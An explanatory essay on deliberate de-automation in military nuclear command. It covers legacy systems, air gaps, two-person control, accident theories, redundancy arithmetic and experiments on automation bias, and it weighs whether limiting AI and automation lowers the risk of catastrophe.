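# Deliberate de-automation as a safety strategy for AI in military command

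## What de-automation means in military command

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) is a US Air Force network that carries emergency messages to forces in the field, including any presidential order to launch nuclear missiles from their silos. Until June 2019 it stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. "It's the age that provides that security," Lt. Col. Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system, said a few months after the disks were gone, as Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. He reasoned that nobody can hack a machine that has no IP address, the number that identifies a device on internet-style networks. That same year, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took nearly the opposite view of old government computers, warning that as they age they can cost more to maintain,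 become more exposed to cyberattack and work less well.

Both could be right, since Rossi was talking about one unusual machine and the auditors were talking about federal computing in general. But their disagreement raises the broader question of whether armed forces lower the risk of catastrophe when they limit automation, or replace one set of failures with another.

De-automation means deliberately leaving a function to people, simpler machinery or isolated equipment, or returning it to them, when a more automated option exists. It takes four forms, which people often treat as the same thing.

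One form of de-automation is to keep old technology. A legacy system is one still in service after its technology has become obsolete. Attackers may have no tools for it, and its operators have had decades to learn its faults. Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A small, old program usually meets these criteria better than a large, new one.

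Old systems are often isolated, but isolation is a separate measure from age, since a new computer can be isolated and many old ones are online. An air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and outside networks. It protects against intruders who work through a network, but not against a saboteur in the building or a fault already in the machine.

Requiring several people to act guards against a different threat, an individual who is disloyal, unwell or mistaken. Under two-person control, no one may act alone, and each person must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other, since otherwise they could not act as a check. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a companion measure, split knowledge, under which no single person has enough information to complete a critical arming or launch procedure.

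Finally, a military can return an automated function to hand operation. This protects against failures of the automation itself, which may give wrong answers or stop giving any. The change may be permanent, or it may only add a manual fallback for when the automation fails or someone switches it off. Lin uses a related criterion in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, where one mark of a less risky use of AI is that people can carry on competently without it.

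A single system can combine several forms of de-automation. A launch order sent through SACCS in 2018 would have passed through a computer of 1970s design with no internet address to a missile crew, who had to cross-check the message and use a dual-key system. Because the forms are combined, if such an arrangement runs for forty years without disaster, it is hard to tell which of its features prevented one, or whether any did.

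### The chain from sensor to weapon

Most of the evidence on de-automation comes from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. These systems are easiest to understand as a chain.

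The process starts with infrared satellites, which detect a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars, which then track it along its course, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. This stage has used software from the beginning. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network that the Air Force completed in 1961, relied on automatic signal processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered radar returns, a task that Hays describes as too difficult for unaided operators.

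The next step is to assess whether the warning is real. The American system uses two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that one kind of error cannot easily affect both. Software combines much of the data. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a program that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America.

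If checks support the warning, a series of scripted conferences brings in more senior people, up to the President, who alone can order nuclear use. According to Hays, an intercontinental attack can leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and some missiles fired from submarines or from nearby leave only minutes. The President proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses a strike option. Staff at the Pentagon's command centre turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several radio and satellite routes at once. The crews who receive it check it against sealed codes they already hold. Most American weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that blocks arming until the right code arrives.

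AI could enter at almost any of these points. Lin argues that machine learning is one more way of programming a computer, so it could in principle go wherever the nuclear enterprise already uses one. Hays suggests possible uses along the whole chain. At the sensors, AI might help to tell a launch from space debris or a solar reflection. During the conferences, it might serve as a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides. For instance, it could simulate how an adversary would react to each option. It might also reroute orders around jamming and strengthen the checks on who is sending them. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch.

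It is hard to establish how far this has gone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner described AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades. Much of the difference is in terminology, because they count older rule-based programs as AI, though Pathfinder is harder to explain that way. By June 2026, Scharre and Depp could point to work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, but they judged that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and operations.

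Those priorities are less reassuring than they seem. Shanahan is particularly worried about AI in the intelligence and conventional systems that feed the nuclear ones, where it may shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. Even with an air gap around the nuclear system itself, AI could still influence leaders through a hand-delivered briefing that it helped write.

The same difficulty affects the most familiar safeguard, a human in the loop, which requires a person to approve an action before it happens. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation, which then goes to the national leader. The leader is in the loop but has only the machine's output to go on. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, makes this problem worse, and Shanahan expects it to be strongest under the time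 pressure and ambiguity of a crisis.

Having a human "in the loop" used to mean more than having a person make the final decision. Klare and Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), recall that people also verified and analysed the warning systems' output and dealt with technical faults as they arose. A government can therefore technically keep its promise of human control while automating most of the work that control used to involve. Much of the practical argument about de-automation concerns the checking that people do before the final decision.

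### Four failures and the always/never requirement

Four things can go wrong in nuclear command, and a safety measure may help with one of them while doing harm on another.

Accidental use covers a weapon that detonates or launches because of a malfunction or mistake. It should also cover a launch in response to a false warning, although this case fits the official categories badly because a President who orders a strike after screens wrongly show incoming missiles has still given a formally valid order. This is also the accident most relevant to AI in warning and assessment. Unauthorised use is use by someone who has access to a weapon but no order. Enemy interference includes jamming, forged data, cyberattack and the physical destruction of links. It can cause any of the other failures, but it needs separate treatment because an opponent studies the defences and adapts to them. The remaining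 failure is that a valid order is not carried out.

American officials summarize all this as the always/never requirement: nuclear weapons must always work when the President properly orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Hays gives the two halves their technical names, positive control and negative control. Cortino and Murphy call them "two outcomes in opposition to each other". *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reprints a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan credits his colleague Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" and says that the military commands have had to attempt the impossible.

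A state that fears an enemy will kill its leaders first can let lower commanders fire on their own authority, which makes retaliation more certain but unauthorised use easier. Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command systems, argues that states which delegate in this way early in a crisis endanger strategic stability. Locks make unauthorised use harder but retaliation less certain. According to Hays, the designers of permissive action links meant them to slow the process down and leave room for human oversight. But a weapon whose code never arrives is useless even if the order was genuine. The link is itself electronic, so it is a safeguard but not an example of de-automation. The rule requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack guards against false alarms, but an enemy who blinds the satellites may leave only the radars to confirm a real attack.

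Each form of de-automation gives up some speed or reliability in exchange for a safeguard. Two-person control stops a rogue officer because either person can halt the procedure by refusing, but this also means that a single casualty may halt it. A manual step gives people a chance to notice something odd, but it uses up minutes when there may be only fifteen in all.

The goals of "never" and "always" do not map neatly onto restraint and automation. Hays allows that well-made AI could give leaders clearer warning data, and so more time for longer conferences among more people, which would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch. He also reports the opposing fear that automated aids at this point would raise the risk of miscalculation. Which effect is larger depends on how the particular system errs and on what people do with its output.

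### Restraint by design and restraint by default

Some of the restraint in American nuclear command was deliberate. During the Cold War, NORAD was responsible for detecting and assessing attacks, while a separate organisation, Strategic Air Command, would carry out any response. Hays says this separation was meant to reduce the risk of automatic or accidental launch. Two-person control is similar in that someone identified a danger and accepted slower action or the need for more personnel to reduce it.

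Much of the old equipment has a different history. Cortino and Murphy describe NC3 as a patchwork that grew over decades without a coherent plan. They attribute its age to deferred modernisation, because after the Cold War attention moved to counterterrorism and responsibility for nuclear systems was scattered across the services. The floppy disks are an example. The Defense Department did defend them by arguing that old technology isolates the system (FedTech, 2016), but Insinna reports that it was already planning that year to replace the storage. If the department had regarded the disks as a safeguard, it would probably have said what would take over their protective role when it scheduled their removal.

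An accidental safeguard can still work. Leaving a machine unconnected can keep intruders out, whatever the reason for it. The history still matters, partly because people who defend an old system after the fact have an incentive to mention its benefits and leave out its costs, so their testimony should be treated with caution. Also, nobody has to maintain a safeguard that nobody chose. A designed safeguard normally comes with tests and training, whereas an obsolete one depends on spare parts and on repair skills that Rossi himself called "very hard to replace". The next upgrade can also remove it without anyone recording the loss. Klare and Liang would address this by deliberately carrying the ageing systems' human checks over into their replacements, without adding software functions that the task does not need.

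### What to compare it with

Even if a de-automation measure removes one danger, it is justified only if it lowers total risk across all four failures compared with the realistic alternative.

The realistic alternative is usually an imperfect automated system. For SACCS it was a gradual move to commercial technology, for which the Air Force planned a new centre to provide constant network defence (Oakes, *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*). Rossi, who defended the old machine, also supported the upgrade but thought it dangerous to assume that his people could run commercial systems the way they ran the existing one. Hays notes more generally that moving from analogue to digital equipment brings speed and resilience, but also cyber weaknesses that the older equipment did not have. Advocates of restraint can also make the comparison unfair by setting a flawed AI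 against an ideal officer who is alert, well informed and unhurried. Shanahan, who wants great caution about AI in this field, still grants that people "will forever remain highly fallible".

The risks in this test are hard to add up. Lin holds that the considerations that make an AI use more or less dangerous have no common unit, and that policymakers should judge how many are present rather than try to compute a score. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about a particular lock or manual step, because they may differ on how much extra chance of a failed retaliation to accept for a smaller chance of an accidental launch. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the right priorities among such goals have changed since the Cold War, and that some features planners then thought necessary are dangerous to carry forward.

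The answer also depends on the weapons. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which pressures a government to launch them on warning, before the attack lands. An error in the warning system is therefore far more dangerous for that government than for one that can wait. Lin points out that giving up such missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings whatever computers a country uses, though he takes no position on whether to do it. A fair comparison may therefore have to include changes to the forces as well as the choice between an old machine and a new one.

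## What safety theory predicts

Nuclear disasters are too rare for anyone to settle the value of de-automation by counting them. People in this debate rely instead on general theories of how complicated systems fail, which researchers developed mostly by studying power plants, aircraft and ships.

### Normal accidents

The best known of these theories grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote a position paper on the accident and blamed the plant's design. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

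Perrow pointed to two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects the others because there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in *When accidents are normal*). When a system has both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw, even if everyone involved does the job properly. Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, though it may still be rare.

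Nuclear warning has both properties at least sometimes. Many sensors and programs feed a few screens, so a fault in one place can look like an attack in another, and staff have little time to work out which it is. The false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 are natural test cases.

Perrow's preferred remedy is modular design. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) contrasts highly integrated systems, which are fast and efficient, with networks of modules whose designers assume that some parts will fail and keep each failure from spreading. Engineers can also test each module separately. An air gap similarly removes connections through which failures could spread, and a manual step restores slack to a fast process. Long familiarity with an old program also helps, but that advantage shrinks whenever engineers attach new equipment to the program.

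Two-person control fits the theory less well, because it adds a part to the system. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

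The theory has serious limits. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are too vague to establish which ones. Perrow himself excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, trained its workers poorly and evaded regulations, so not everyone was trying hard to be safe. A missile force that neglected maintenance could have the same kind of disaster even with very simple equipment.

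Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but think his conclusion was too bleak. He held that some systems with catastrophic potential should not exist, because every effort to make them safer also makes them more complex. They reply that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means duplicating parts or checks in case one fails. Engineers can also remove a hazard, cut unnecessary complexity or separate parts that have no need to interact. In their view, designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems for extra functions and efficiency, while "simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals".

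That is probably the best theoretical argument for de-automation, since it implies that a military can gain safety by giving up performance. But the claim is qualified by "usually", and it may not hold for a government that plans to launch its missiles before an attack lands, because speed is one of that government's basic goals.

### High-reliability organisations

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They attributed this record to leaders who gave safety as much priority as performance, a strong shared culture instilled by training, constant learning from near misses, and extensive redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear (the cables that stop a landing plane), and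 even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

If high-reliability theorists are right, how well people run a system matters more than how automated it is. A disciplined command could adopt new software safely, and it could also keep a laborious manual procedure reliable for decades. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer automation or manual procedures.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that the theory applies to tightly coupled systems. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The aircraft carrier studies also took place in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather. On this reading, these successes support Perrow's view.

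The comparison is also limited because a mistaken refusal has different consequences in the two settings. A junior sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one, and a mistaken stop usually leads to little more than another approach. In nuclear command, a mistaken refusal may breach the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose nuclear weapons because they should have favoured the more optimistic theory. There had been no accidental nuclear war, leaders had every reason to make preventing one a priority, and the armed forces trained their people intensively and kept them apart from civilian life. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls, some during the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that individual common sense, rather than safeguards that worked as intended, had often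 prevented war in these episodes.

The result favours Perrow, but a high-reliability theorist can reply that sensible individuals are what good training produces, and that nuclear war did not happen. Sagan concedes some of this in a passage reprinted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, where he says the commands did worse than people knew, but still "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". His evidence that the official safeguards were weaker than they looked is stronger than his evidence about what a simpler system would have done in their place.

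### Three problems with redundancy

The two theories disagree most directly about redundancy, which is appealing because it can make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* quotes Sagan as saying that this holds "if independent and connected in a parallel manner", meaning that the parts fail for unrelated reasons and any one of them can do the job alone.

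After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* with three reasons why more guards might mean less security.

The first was common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had made the same mistake on each, leaving the O-ring seals off the new oil plugs. Adding guards creates a common-cause problem too, because each recruit is another insider who might help a thief get past the others.

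Sagan's second reason was social shirking, where people check less carefully when they believe someone else is checking too. The third was overcompensation, where an organisation that feels protected takes more risk. The cold-weather launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* is an example. Dulac and colleagues say the managers who approved it were relying partly on a backup O-ring, which failed after the first one did.

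Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and added guards to it. Common-cause errors could make the system worse as it grew. Shirking made it inefficient and aggravated the common-cause problem, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. Such a simulation can show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how large the effects are at a real site.

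In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn suggested other ways extra guards could backfire, such as by damaging morale. But he pointed out that all these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, which Sagan accepted, and not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same reply applies to second checkers in nuclear command, and how much they help depends on numbers.

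### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose, for illustration, that two people each check a warning report and each misses 10% of its errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. The second checker therefore catches 90% of the errors the first missed.

Suppose half of each person's misses come from a shared cause, such as a misleading display that both read. Those errors, 5% of the total, get past both people. Each person's other misses, also 5% of all errors, overlap only by chance, which adds 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The joint miss rate is about 5.25%, more than five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

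Adding a third checker hardly helps. If the checkers missed errors independently, the miss rate would fall to 0.1%, but with the same shared cause it stays just above 5%, because all three are still reading the misleading display. A different source of information would help more than another checker. This is the reason for requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, and it also counts against having two officers check one machine's output.

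Shirking can cancel the remaining benefit of a second checker. If half of all misses still have a shared cause, and having a partner makes each person miss 18% of errors instead of 10%, the pair does about as well as one careful person alone. Overcompensation has a similar effect. If commanders trust the double check and allow nearly twice as many risky situations, about as many errors will go undetected as with a single checker. The one-half figure is only illustrative, and experiments would have to measure how often real checkers' misses share a cause.

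Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose using calculations of this kind in nuclear policy. They borrow the event tree from civil reactor safety. It maps the steps from a first fault to an accident and gives each a probability. In their example, an AI system generates false threat data. Other systems may correct it, or operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both defences fail, the false data shapes a strike recommendation. The risk from that first fault is the probability that every safeguard fails. An analyst therefore has to estimate how often operators fail when the other systems have already failed. Multiplying the two ordinary failure rates would repeat the mistake of treating 5.25% as 1%.

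The arithmetic changes if the two people, instead of looking for errors, must both act before anything happens. Let p be the chance that one person commits a wrongful act over some period, and q the chance that one person fails to act on a valid order. If the two are independent, the chance of a wrongful act falls from p to p². But a valid order now fails if either person fails to act, so the chance of failure rises from q to 1 − (1 − q)². The results for p = 0.001 and q = 0.01 are shown below, along with two other arrangements for comparison.

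| Who must act | Chance of a wrongful act | Chance of failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two people | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Either of two people | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three people | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring both people to act makes a wrongful act a thousand times less likely and nearly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. The rule's value depends on how often each danger arises. If a valid order were certain to come in the same period, the rule would be worthwhile only if a wrongful act were at least ten times as bad as a failure to act. If the chance of such an order were one in a hundred, the rule would be worthwhile even if a wrongful act were a tenth as bad as a failure. A valid order to use nuclear weapons may never come, although opportunities for wrongdoing exist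 every day. The calculation leaves out deterrence, since an enemy who expects orders to fail may be more willing to attack.

The last row of the table shows that the conflict between "always" and "never" depends partly on staffing. Requiring any two of three people to act meets both goals better than relying on one person, but it takes more people and equipment.

All these figures assume that people fail independently, which is most plausible when the threat is a single disloyal officer. The assumption fails when a forged or mistaken order looks genuine to everyone who receives it. If half of each person's wrongful acts came from shared causes like this, requiring two people would only cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Nuclear two-person procedures therefore protect much better against a disloyal officer than against a false alarm that has already convinced the President.

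### The ironies of automation

The arithmetic treats a person's error rate as fixed, but automation changes it. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about industrial plants and draws some examples from aircraft.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with designers who see the operator as unreliable and want to remove him. They automate what they can and leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. Because he no longer does the easy parts of the job, he loses the practice that would have prepared him for the hard parts.

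Taking over from automation requires physical skill, which declines without use. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time monitoring the automation, a formerly expert operator may perform like a beginner. Yet an emergency requires more skill than usual, because something is probably already wrong with the plant.

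The operator also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. That is as long as the warning time for some intercontinental attacks. An officer taking over from a failed warning system during an attack would have no such time to prepare.

Monitoring an automated system can be difficult. Bainbridge cites studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for a person to decide whether to accept a computer's decisions when the computer is making them because human judgement is not good enough.

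People who assess warning data themselves every day keep the knowledge they would need if the software went wrong, which is a strong argument for always leaving some of the work to people. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them simulators. She warns that the first generation to supervise an automated plant may be relying on skills it acquired under manual control, which later generations will never have had.

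The same reasoning counts against a manual fallback that nobody practises. It may pass an inspection, but the people who take over when the machine fails will be out of practice. Training can only partly prepare them, because it can't simulate faults that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators so rarely have to step in. A military that automates to save on personnel is unlikely to want to make that investment.

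Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary when a failure develops within seconds, so she does not oppose automation in general. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the process. She also reports mixed results for computer assistance. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complicated cockpit simulator. Her paper is a short review of other people's research on industrial and flight control, so it identifies ways automation can fail but does not measure how common they are in military command.

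### Danzig's diet

Bainbridge was concerned with honest mistakes and equipment faults. An intelligent enemy is a different reason to use less automation. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made this argument about government computing in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). The title means that digital systems both feed and poison their users, because the features that make the technology useful also make it insecure.

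The former Navy secretary called his remedy "a strategy of abnegation". FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014) reported his view that critical systems should have no more digital capability than their core mission needs. His example was the office printer, which may also scan, fax and exchange data with other devices over a network that many of its owners do not know about. Each extra function gives an attacker another way in.

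In a later talk, *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That*, Danzig (2015) connected this to common-cause failure. Once-independent processes that come to depend on the same digital technology share a point of failure, so an attacker can make them fail together. He advised planners to assume that every digital system is contested territory, to seek lean systems, and to include analogue equipment and people among the subsystems. Malicious code that disables a computer will probably leave a person or an analogue circuit working, even though neither is necessarily more reliable than the computer.

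Danzig acknowledged the drawbacks when he told the government to "forsake some efficiencies, speed or capabilities". He said in his talk that digital technology helps people in an emergency to see what is happening, coordinate a response, move resources to where they are needed, and diagnose faults. A command that gives up these functions may be harder to hack but slower to recover from a bombing. It is also unclear who should decide what the core mission requires, since most functions in a military system have an office that considers them essential.

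He also proposed a limit on insecurity. As Starks reported for Roll Call, the United States should not let its systems become so weak that it would probably be unwilling to make a decision or unable to act on one. This standard mostly concerns the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Against a capable hacker, a simpler system may be more likely to deliver a valid order, though people often assume that de-automation gives up some certainty of retaliation in exchange for protection against accidents.

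### When removing automation pays

All these arguments concern either how often errors happen or how much harm they do, and multiplying the two gives the expected harm. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that people assessing warnings by hand make 20 errors per 1,000 assessments, and that each error does one unit of harm on average. An automated system makes 5 errors per 1,000, but each does 10 units of harm on average. The people cause 20 units of harm per 1,000 assessments and the system causes 50, so the system is more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors.

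Removing it would save 30 units, but against that stand the lost speed, the extra staff and any attacks that only the software would have caught. In general, if e is the error rate, c the average harm per error, and L the loss per assessment from giving up the automation's other benefits, then removal pays when

e(machine) × c(machine) > e(people) × c(people) + L.

If removing the machine loses no speed or capability (L = 0), removal is worthwhile when the greater harm from each machine error outweighs the errors' rarity. In the example, the machine makes errors a quarter as often as people do, so removal is worthwhile if its errors are more than four times as harmful as theirs. Any loss of speed or capability raises that threshold.

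There is good reason to expect some automated errors to do more harm than human ones. A fault in a program recurs wherever that program runs, whereas a tired analyst's mistakes affect only that analyst's work. Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. But whether automated errors are more harmful depends on the system, and a frightened officer with authority to fire can also make a very harmful mistake. The amount of harm also depends on how often other people catch the errors. Suppose people make 20 errors per 1,000 cases and a machine makes 5, and every uncaught error does the same harm. If colleagues catch 90% of the people's errors but only half of the machine's, because they trust it, they miss 2 of the people's errors per 1,000 cases and 2.5 of the machine's.

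The answer can easily reverse if the people who take over have lost their skills. If they make 60 errors per 1,000 instead of 20, they cause more harm than the machine did. A government that brings back manual assessment therefore has to use the error rate of the staff it will actually have, and include the cost of training them in L. It should also compare removing the automation with making its errors less harmful. If engineers could limit each automated error to 3 units of harm, for example by making the software show its evidence and wait for an independent check, the total would fall to 15 units and the automation would be worth keeping.

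Saltini and Pan would judge any such arrangement by its result, whether it runs on "floppy disks or frontier AI". They suggest that nuclear states might agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They acknowledge that their methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may be unable to estimate the risk with any confidence.

The historical record cannot fill that gap. The world has gone about eighty years without an accidental nuclear war, but there would have been a one in twenty chance of that even at a constant risk of 3.7% a year. The record therefore provides too little evidence to distinguish a good command system from a very dangerous one. Better estimates have to come from the separate terms of the comparison, starting with how often people catch a machine's mistakes and each other's.

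## Experiments on automated aids and second checkers

Experimenters have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied this in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They divided automation bias into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong recommendation despite contrary information.

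### An unreliable aid in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, described an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep the aircraft on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to another six. The researchers told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

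Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. Students expected the aid to miss some events, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of them, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt they could leave the gauges and map to the aid missed more events and followed more wrong recommendations.

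The aid nevertheless raised the students' overall scores. In the table, the middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On these figures, each failure of the aid added about four times as many student errors as each success prevented. If the students had kept relying on it to the same extent, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. It failed on 12 in 100, so it was worth having if all errors did equal harm.

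That is a big proviso in military warning. The students made about 16 errors per 100 events without the aid and 11 with it, so they would have been better off without it if the errors they made with it were, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as those they made without it. The aid had little other benefit, since students who had it tracked the target no better and found the task just as difficult.

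Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today reported on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

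The same article mentions a study by other researchers that comes close to a direct test of de-automation. Among crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. With paper, crews must look up each symptom themselves, which may explain the difference.

### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

People might follow a wrong recommendation because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and trust the machine more. A rule that officers must open the raw sensor data would help only in the first case.

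Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported that one engine was on fire while the gauges showed the other engine failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures. The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other information. This is encouraging because better displays and training can change where people look.

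Later work was less encouraging. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had people supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some commission errors, in which participants followed a wrong diagnosis, came from incomplete checking. But some participants saw the contradictory readings and discounted them, and others called up the right readings without taking them in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". An officer can therefore follow a rule to check the raw data and still miss what it shows.

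Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure of the aid affected participants more strongly than repeated good advice. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Crews may therefore need to experience wrong advice in training, because Skitka's students had been told about the aid's faults and still followed it.

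*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the cockpit design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. It concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and that each philosophy has its own risks.

Participants in Skitka's scenarios also preferred doing something to doing nothing. She asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear power plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. They tended to side with whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when failing to act might release radioactivity. In a similar scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, the preference for stopping disappeared if the driver was in a dangerous neighbourhood.

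For a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground, both waiting and launching could be disastrous, and the scenarios don't show which fear would influence it more. Shutting down a reactor is also a cautious choice, unlike launching a missile, so the students may have preferred to act partly because acting was safer.

### Adding a second crew member

Adding a second person is an obvious remedy when one person overlooks a machine's errors. Skitka's team tested this with 144 students, 96 in pairs and 48 alone, using the same simulator and a similarly imperfect aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The partner shared responsibility for monitoring but also worked through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

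On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If each member of a pair had independently missed 1.85 of the six events, the pair would have missed only about 0.6. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in a journal article that teams and individuals were equally prone to both errors.

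Both partners relied on the same aid, and each could leave the monitoring to the other, so they were far from independent. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

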